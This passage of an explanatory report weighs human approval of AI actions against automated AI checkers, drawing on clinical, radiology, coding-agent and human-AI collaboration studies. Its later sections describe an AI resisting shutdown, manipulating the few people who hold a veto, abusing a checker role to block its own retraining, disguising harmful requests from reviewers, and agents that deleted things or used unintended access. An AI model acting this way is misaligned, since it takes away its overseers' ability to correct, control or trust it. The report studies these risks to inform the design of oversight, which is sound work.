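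The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without AI Consult and 48% with it, so most of the errors remained.

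The reviewers judged care from notes that AI Consult helped clinicians write, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI ran the study themselves, and both benefit if the product looks good.

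The share of visits in which the clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians seem to have learned from the checker, which is some evidence that checks don't erode skill. They may also have learned what kind of note avoids a red alert.

### Why the randomised trial's raw counts point the other way

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of whether patients benefit, run at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to AI Consult, left 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

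Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Based on these counts, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 8% higher with AI, an odds ratio of 1.08. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and clinicians with and without AI were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If one clinic has sicker patients, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have more failures, even if the AI has no effect. The following invented figures show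 how this can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because half of its patients are at the clinic with sicker people. Agweyu and colleagues' adjusted analysis accounts for such differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, since a few with unusually many failures could skew the totals for a group of about 50.

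The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but they are not independent because the analysis partly pools the clinics' data.

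The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but probably not a smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The notes did improve. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. This might not reduce failures within two weeks for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover, so many errors do no visible harm in that time, and harm from untreated high blood pressure may take years to appear. AI Consult also left some habits unchanged, such as how often clinicians correctly used antibiotics for feverish patients.

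The check's benefit is uncertain, so its low cost matters. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost, but this comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

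Clinicians often dismiss ordinary drug alerts altogether. At Penda, however, they took some action on more than three-quarters of the red alerts, though they usually didn't do everything the model recommended. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they must have followed it in part or in full in most of the unjustified decisions (at least 484).

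Whether clinicians used their freedom well depends on whether partial compliance counts as following the advice. If it doesn't, they failed to follow at least 723 of the 918 good pieces of advice (79%), even assuming they never fully followed any of the 82 that were neutral or worse. That resembles the alert fatigue at other hospitals. If partial compliance does count, they rejected only 16% to 25% of the good advice, which looks like a fairly effective soft block.

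Advice that the panel rated safe and appropriate may still have been unnecessary, such as a suggestion to record one more detail. The panel also assessed only visits that produced a red alert, so its ratings cannot show how many serious errors AI Consult missed.

### Would a hard block have helped?

A hard block would have prevented clinicians from ignoring so much good advice. It would have imposed about 22 sound recommendations for every harmful or inappropriate one. The advice may also be able to do more than the trial showed, because clinicians mostly followed it only in part.

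The delays in Philadelphia are a reason for caution, however. The block there applied to only one pair of drugs with a well-established danger, and it still delayed treatment for four patients in six months. Penda's red alerts cover almost everything a clinician writes. Even at the end of the 2025 study, they appeared after the first entries in about 35% of visits, and Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day. A hard block on every red alert would create hundreds of disputes a day for someone else to settle. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

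A hard block also needs a clear condition for letting the clinician continue. The Philadelphia software had one because it only had to check whether the order included both drugs. AI Consult gives written advice, often with several parts, so the model would have to judge whether the clinician had done enough. Penda had a milder form of this problem during testing, when acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, sometimes of notes that the clinician had not finished. If the model controlled whether a visit could go ahead, clinicians would have a strong incentive to write whatever let them continue, as some did with earlier hard stops.

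It would make more sense for a few of the alerts to block the clinician from proceeding. The alert for missing vital signs is a good candidate, since a clinician can usually measure them within minutes and a false block does little harm. That check does not need a language model. For a potentially lethal prescription, the software could hold the order until a senior colleague releases it by telephone, much as a trading firm's risk department releases a blocked order. Clinicians should probably still be able to override alerts that dispute a diagnosis, because they have examined the patient and the model has seen only the notes.

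### When clinicians judge an AI's reading

In a well-known experiment, hundreds of professional radiologists read scans with or without an AI's assessment. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. But those with access to its assessment did no better on average than those without, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, discusses the experiment in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*.

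The radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight relative to their own. They also overlooked that both assessments were often based on the same evidence, which is the double-counting described earlier, and they did worse when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave their own assessments instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's, so the experiment did not strictly test human approval. But a reviewer with a veto would also need to know when to trust their own reading over the machine's.

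Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake of trusting AI when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions made their readings much less accurate, even among the most experienced. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as part of the evidence that clinicians defer to AI even when it is mistaken.

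The two experiments are consistent. A reviewer can both reject too many correct answers and accept too many wrong ones, and telling people to trust the AI more, or less, reduces one mistake but increases the other. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. A radiologist who reviews them overturns 40% of its errors, which corrects 40 scans, but also overturns 5% of its right answers, which spoils 45. That leaves 895 correct, five fewer than the AI got alone.

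One remedy is to change what the reviewer sees. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs and asked what an AI should show when it passes a case to them. When the evidence supported several treatments, they preferred a summary of the options. When the AI had seen too few similar cases to make a reliable recommendation, they shifted towards wanting none at all. Withholding a poor recommendation would keep it from swaying the reviewer, but only if the AI can detect when its recommendations are unreliable. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't establish whether either display would reduce errors.

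### When a physician signs off on AI care

Google researchers tested something much closer to human approval in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). In their simulation, an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scripted cases. The researchers instructed it not to tell patients a diagnosis or treatment. It drafted a medical note and a message to the patient, and an experienced primary care physician could edit both. The physician then approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

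A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had written each draft.

| Who wrote the draft | Main diagnosis correct | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20.0% |
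| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |

Reviewers approved the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved its diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same reviewers did more good when they checked people, partly because the AI's drafts were better and left less to correct. That does not explain why they so often made the AI's diagnosis worse.

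The reviewers may have added more in other ways. They removed details that the system had invented and added advice to seek more urgent care, which could matter more to a patient's safety than a more precise diagnosis. They also needed about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on whole consultations by text. But other physicians rated only half of the reviewers' final decisions on the AI's cases favourably. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the experiment probably underestimates clinicians, because none of them normally work this way.

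There is much less evidence from real patients. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*. Graft-versus-host disease can occur after a transplant of blood-forming cells, when the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. An algorithm called daGOAT decided whether a patient should receive a preventive drug, and physicians could veto its decision. According to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, the algorithm monitored more than 140 changing clinical measurements, more than a doctor could readily weigh, and most physicians and patients let it prescribe.

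This shows that doctors will work with a veto over an AI but, like agreement rates, it does not show that the veto catches errors. A physician who cannot follow 140 measurements may approve because the algorithm is right or because the physician has no practical way to tell that it is wrong.

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot could have provided better evidence. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that a physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the system can continue alone, with random audits afterwards. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that there are no plans for an independent evaluation, or for the company to publish its own. It also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to see patients and look for other problems. An evaluation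 that counted only wrong renewals would miss illnesses those visits might have found.

In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, more than 83% of clinicians opposed letting AI write any kind of new prescription without a clinician's approval. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% favoured letting AI renew low-risk drugs without approval. The clinicians' caution may reflect good judgement about which errors reviewers catch, but it may also come from worry about blame or their own role, and the survey cannot separate these reasons.

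When a dose needs frequent small changes, even a careful reviewer can harm patients by being slow. Medical Economics describes a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The trial compared the AI with ordinary care, not with the same AI under a doctor's approval, so approval might account for only some of the delay.

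### What a direct comparison would need

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The randomised trial tested different ways for clinicians and AI to work together on diagnosis. It used test cases instead of patients, and working together on a diagnosis is not the same as holding a veto over a treatment. The Philadelphia trial compared a machine with a human in the same role, but both were checking doctors.

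AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13%, while the reviewing physicians in Google's simulation worsened the AI's diagnosis more often than they improved it. This is weak evidence that AI checks better than people do, because the two studies had different proposers. AI Consult was checking clinical officers with much less training than physicians, and the physicians were checking a system that diagnosed more accurately than either group of people who did the same job. Both results may only mean that a check helps more when the proposer makes more errors. If so, exchanging the roles within either study might have made little difference to who caught which errors.

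A trial could settle this by giving the same clinicians and the same AI cases with known answers, and randomly choosing for each case which of them proposes a treatment and which checks it. The researchers would count the harmful plans that got through and the good plans that the checker stopped. They would also need to vary whether a block is hard or soft, since the Philadelphia and Nairobi results suggest this may matter as much as who does the checking. Because researchers could choose how many errors the cases contain, such a trial would need far fewer than 139,000 participants. It could not measure the effect on patients' health, but it could show which design deserves a trial large enough to do so.

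## What happens to each check as AI becomes more capable?

If a check helps more when the proposer makes more errors, human approval should lose value as AI improves. A machine limit should gain value, because people will keep making errors and the machine will get better at catching them. A simple calculation supports this, and experiments on people working with AI mostly do too. But the calculation assumes that errors do no more harm than before, that people can see the errors that remain, and that the AI has no aims of its own.

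### The formula with a better AI

The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 60% of errors and blocks 3% of good actions. As before, a false block counts as 1 unit of harm and an error as 20. When the AI errs in 2% of decisions, the check prevents 0.24 units of harm per decision and causes about 0.03. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the check prevents only 0.001 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.012 units but still causes about 0.03, because there are about as many good actions to block by mistake. The harm prevented equals the harm caused at an error rate of about 0.25%. Below that rate, the human veto does more harm than good, even if the reviewer's time is free.

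If a person proposes actions and errs in 5% of decisions, an AI checker that catches half of those errors and blocks 5% of good actions prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes about 0.05. A better checker that catches 90% of the errors and blocks 1% of good actions prevents 0.90 units and causes about 0.01, which roughly doubles the net benefit of the check.

The value of a check is not the same as the quality of the whole arrangement, though. With the numbers above, the harm per decision is:

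| Arrangement | From errors | From false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Human proposes, better AI checks | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| AI proposes, human checks | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| AI alone | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

The machine limit prevents most of the harm that people do, but the remaining harm is still over five times as much as when the AI acts alone. If only average error rates mattered, an AI this capable should need neither a human veto nor human proposers. The case for involving people therefore has to rest on something these averages leave out.

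### When more is at stake

One such thing is the size of the loss. At an error rate of 0.1%, the human veto is worth having again once an error does about 50 times as much harm as a false block. Organisations tend to trust better systems with more important work, so *L* may rise as *e* falls. Suppose a company cuts its AI's error rate from 2% to 0.1%, then stops using it to draft invoices and uses it to transfer the company's money, where an error does 2,000 times as much harm as a false block. The expected loss per decision rises from 0.4 to 2 units. The same reviewer now prevents 1.2 units of harm per decision, five times as much as before the AI improved.

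The number of decisions also matters. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day and errs in 2% of them makes 20 errors, of which the reviewer misses eight. One that makes 50,000 decisions a day and errs in 0.1% makes 50 errors. If the reviewer can still read only 1,000 decisions, about 49 of those errors get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this problem in fields where anyone can submit work for review, such as patent applications. If the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are less likely on average to be valid.

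Naito's calculation is about institutions that cannot control how much people send them. A company can keep review from falling behind by slowing its own AI down or restricting what it does, but the company then loses some of the benefit of using AI.

### Errors that people cannot see

The calculation also depends on the reviewer still catching 60% of errors as the AI improves. That is unlikely if the AI stops making obvious errors first. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. Twelve are obvious, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. The other eight are subtle, and the reviewer catches 15% of them. Overall, the reviewer catches 12 of the 20, or 60%. If the next version of the AI makes only the eight subtle errors, the same reviewer catches 15%. The human veto then does slightly more harm than good at an error rate of 0.8%, well above the earlier break-even point of 0.25%.

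Invisible errors also make the AI look more accurate than it is. The reviewer in this example finds about one error per 1,000 decisions. An organisation that counted only those errors would estimate the AI's error rate at about 0.1%, when it is 0.8%, and might abolish the review as a result. Losing the review would do little harm, because it was doing little good, but the organisation would overestimate how much power it could safely give the AI.

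Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often people are right when an AI is wrong. They put questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, or more than a quarter of the AI's mistakes. A rule that used confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the people's answer scored 69.3%, barely better than the AI alone. This was partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

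The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, for the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. But they improved mainly where one of the suggestions was correct. Where the AI was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped people work with long documents and find facts, but it did not help them spot deception at all.

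These were members of the public, and specialists would probably catch more in their own fields. But GPT-5-mini is far from the best AI of late 2026, and a stronger system's errors may be harder to spot. An AI reviewer might catch some errors that people miss, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may share blind spots with the system it checks. The same overlap in errors limits joint decisions.

### What experiments on people and AI together have found

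The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments. Both report differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

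Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, and that people who are bad at it do not. If so, reviewers lose the ability to spot the AI's mistakes around the time the AI overtakes them.

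Those experiments mostly used older and simpler AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an analysis of experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and AI agents find new experiments and update the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

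In the 2026 analysis, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when the people were stronger. This is what we would expect if people benefit mainly by adopting the answers of a better AI, and it fits the drop in errors among the Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult. The difference between the shortfall of −0.35 and the −0.23 of 2024 does not establish a trend, because the margins of error overlap and the experiments differ.

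Neither analysis tests a veto directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. That person could replace a right answer with a wrong one, which a reviewer who can only block an action cannot do. Where blocking an action does little harm, a veto should therefore do less damage than these results imply. The analyses also measure average performance, so an experiment in which people spoiled ten easy answers and prevented one disaster would count against human review. They are good evidence that human review does not usually improve the average work of a stronger AI, but weak evidence about rare and very harmful errors.

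The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports dividing the work rather than having one side review all of it. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers may also catch less because they make less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice more automatically and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

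Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, explain why paying people to stay alert becomes harder as AI improves. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a firm cannot see how carefully a reviewer works, so it pays a bonus *R* for every output that turns out to be correct. Careful review makes an output correct only if the AI made an error and the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability *e·c*. If careful review costs the reviewer effort worth *k*, it is worth the trouble only when

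*R* ≥ *k*/(*e·c*)

If a reviewer's effort is worth $1 and review catches 60% of errors, the bonus must be at least $83 when the AI errs in 2% of cases and $1,667 when it errs in 0.1%. The firm would also have to pay the bonus for nearly every output, because nearly every output would be correct even without review.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Athey and colleagues' model of authority gives a similar reason to prefer a worse AI. Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors.

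*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on how accurate the outputs are, it must rise without limit to keep reviewers careful as the AI's errors disappear. The paper proposes planting errors. If one output in 20 contains a deliberate mistake and the reviewer earns a bonus for each one corrected, careful review earns the same average bonus however good the AI is. With the numbers above, a bonus of about $33 is enough, at an average cost of $1 per output.

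Planted errors work only if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. This should keep reviewers alert to known kinds of error, but a firm cannot plant a kind that nobody has noticed yet. The firm must also pay for each review, which may not be worthwhile if the AI almost never errs and its errors do little harm.

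Workers may switch suddenly from doing a task themselves to accepting whatever the AI produces. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and check nothing. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing, and a small improvement in the AI can change which of the two is better.

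In one illustration, a worker who does the task alone succeeds 75% of the time, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. If doing the task takes effort worth one unit and the worker cannot detect the AI's errors, the worker is better off delegating once 14 × (0.75 − *p*) is less than 1, where *p* is the AI's success rate. This happens when *p* passes about 68%. If the AI improves from 67% to 69%, the worker goes from delegating nothing to delegating everything, and the success rate drops from 75% to 69%. Nobody has made a mistake or trusted the AI too much. The worker has saved effort, and the employer bears most of the loss.

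Workers who are good at checking fare better, because they can delegate and still catch errors. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking helps, and that the switch becomes gradual if delegating a large share of the work has extra drawbacks. They also fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with an AI that itself matched them in 14, but took about a third less time with the AI. The difference in accuracy is only two cases, so the data illustrate the model but don't confirm it.

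Reviewers who make an effort may still lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill constant, people must work through this share of the cases themselves:

γ/(φ·*e* + γ)

If people gain ten times as much skill from working on a case where the AI fails as they lose by leaving a case to the AI, they must work through a large share of cases to maintain their skill. That share is half when the AI fails in 10% of cases, 91% when it fails in 1%, and 99% when it fails in 0.1%. At that point the AI saves very little work. But these figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If they learn even a tenth as much as from a failure, the share they must work through at a 1% failure rate drops from 91% to about 48%.

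People may not find out whether the AI has overtaken them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors stay uncertain about a machine's quality because they check its decisions selectively and explore too little. Planted errors and random samples with known answers would help too.

### How people review software agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, provide some of the best evidence on how people approve AI actions in everyday use. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

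Approval rates alone cannot show how many errors users catch, so Anthropic ran a test with known answers. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which a trained model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

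| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

Requiring the testers' approval on top of the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product, and its testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and real ones may be harder to spot. Even if developers caught three times as many as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

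Users reject about 3% of requests, so if nearly all of those were harmless, *f* is about 3%, as in the worked example. By the formula, with a catch rate of 13.6% and an agent that errs in 0.1% of its actions, human approval is worth having only if an error does at least about 220 times as much harm as a false block. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. At those rates, and with the same agent, the automated check is worth having if an error does at least about five times as much harm as a false block. But the 52 cases are a small sample, and they include only actions that employees refused or someone flagged afterwards, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

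Frequent approval requests also drive people to stop checking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the requests switched off. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used its coding agent, Codex, had allowed it to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which lets Codex do almost anything.

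Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards automated review. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which Codex works freely inside a restricted area and a separate AI reviews requests to go beyond it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the area. The other 720 would otherwise have needed a person's review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and asked the user in the other three.

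OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. But in tests it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent went further than the user intended. The reviewer differs from a careless user in which requests it refuses.

Here one AI proposes and another checks, so this is neither of the two basic designs. People set the rules and settle disputes the AIs cannot. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose which kind of review to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense because a large *L* can justify review even when the catch rate is poor. People may also do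 better when they review fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, although many of the rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous.

### A checker with aims of its own

A capable AI that pursued the wrong aims could do much more harm than one that made honest mistakes. It might also resist human vetoes, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Even a small risk of being stopped adds up over time. A system with a 1% chance of being stopped each month has only a 30% chance of running for ten years without interruption.

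*The Veto Variable* reviews the evidence that AI systems have an incentive to avoid shutdown. A theorem by Turner and colleagues, for example, shows that in many simplified environments most possible goals favour keeping options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards such behaviour, and that the odds of it choosing to preserve itself may be no better than even. *The Veto Variable* replies that stopping a system early makes any unfinished goal less likely to succeed, however the goal was selected, but concedes that this doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

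A machine may still have reason to accept correction if it is unsure of its goals, as in the off-switch game, or if it expects people to catch its mistakes. A goal of promoting human welfare is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A system with this goal would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it might manipulate the few people able to override it. If ten people out of eight billion held the veto, halving their welfare would reduce the total by less than one part in a billion. The system could also make itself so indispensable that people kept the formal power to stop it but never dared to use it.

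A machine limit would give such a system a veto. It could block an order to retrain it, replace it or switch it off, and it could let harmful actions through when they suited its aims. Neither would necessarily show up in its average error rates. A checker that reviews 50,000 actions a day and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them makes about 200 false blocks a day, and people would struggle to pick out the two or three that it made on purpose.

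Human approval does not reliably stop such a system either. A system trying to do harm would choose actions that reviewers tend to miss, or wait until they were tired. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, a single attempt succeeds 86% of the time. But a reviewer who catches one attempt can shut the system down and investigate, which may prevent all the later ones. If serious harm required ten actions, each with the same independent chance of being caught, reviewers would catch at least one 77% of the time. Even an inattentive reviewer is therefore a useful safeguard against a plan that requires many actions, though not against one that requires only one.

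Automated review has a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it for protection from an AI that hides its intentions, because a scheming agent could make a harmful request look harmless or act only where the reviewer isn't watching. Anthropic tries to make deception harder by showing its automated reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations.

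AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their instructions. In the cases Anthropic describes, agents deleted things or used access nobody had meant them to use, apparently while trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. Such incidents are good evidence that capable agents take actions their users would not approve, but weaker evidence that they have hidden aims.

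### Competence is not trustworthiness

An AI is competent if it can do a task well, and trustworthy if it will use that ability as people intend. Greater competence does not guarantee trustworthiness and makes a lack of it more dangerous. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), describing OpenAI's automated code review, say that people cannot assume code-writing systems are "trustworthy or correct". Each design needs both qualities, in different forms:

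| | Human approval | Machine limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's competence | It makes good proposals and gives reviewers the facts they need | It catches errors that people miss and blocks few good actions |
| AI's trustworthiness | It does not mislead reviewers or exploit their blind spots | It does not block actions, or let them through, to serve its own aims |
| People's competence | They can catch the errors that the AI still makes | They can still do the work well themselves |
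| People's control | They can stop the AI and undo what it has done | They can change the limit or switch it off without its permission |

The last row matters most when trust is in doubt. A learned checker that can impose a hard block on ordinary actions should have no power over orders to correct or remove it. Otherwise, people could not fix a checker with the wrong aims, and it would become harder to get around as it became more competent.

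Trustworthiness is harder to test than competence, because an AI might behave well only while being watched or until it has enough power. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the worst thing the AI could do.

In the first table above, letting the AI act alone does about 0.09 units less harm per decision than having a person propose and the AI check. But suppose an AI in charge might also cause a disaster that it could not cause as a checker. If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a false block, keeping the human as proposer is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 11,000 per decision. An organisation could rule out a rate that high with about 34,000 trouble-free decisions, provided the AI behaved the same way throughout. If the disaster would be a million times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 11 million, and the organisation would need about 34 million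 trouble-free decisions. Even that record would be weak evidence about an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity. Restricting what an AI can reach, such as how much money it can move in a day, therefore reduces both the possible damage and the amount of evidence people need before they let it act alone.

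## Who sets the limits and who answers for the outcome?

People who agree on how often a checker catches errors and blocks good actions can still disagree about whether to use it, because missed errors and blocked good actions hurt different people. Suppose a company reviews requests for a $2,000 medical procedure, and 20 of every 100 requests are for patients who do not need it. The company refuses 16 of those 20, but also 8 of the 80 for patients who do need it.

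Whoever pays for treatment saves $48,000, but only $32,000 of that comes from avoiding needless procedures, and eight patients miss care they needed. If the harm to each of them, valued in money, exceeds the price of the procedure by more than $4,000, the review does more harm than good overall, although the payer is still $48,000 better off. Someone would still have to decide whose losses should count, even with more accurate figures.

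In trading, a firm that sets a poor limit usually bears much of the loss itself, as Citigroup did. When health insurers or government agencies set poor limits, the harm can fall mainly on other people, so it matters more who controls those limits and who answers for them.

### What European law requires

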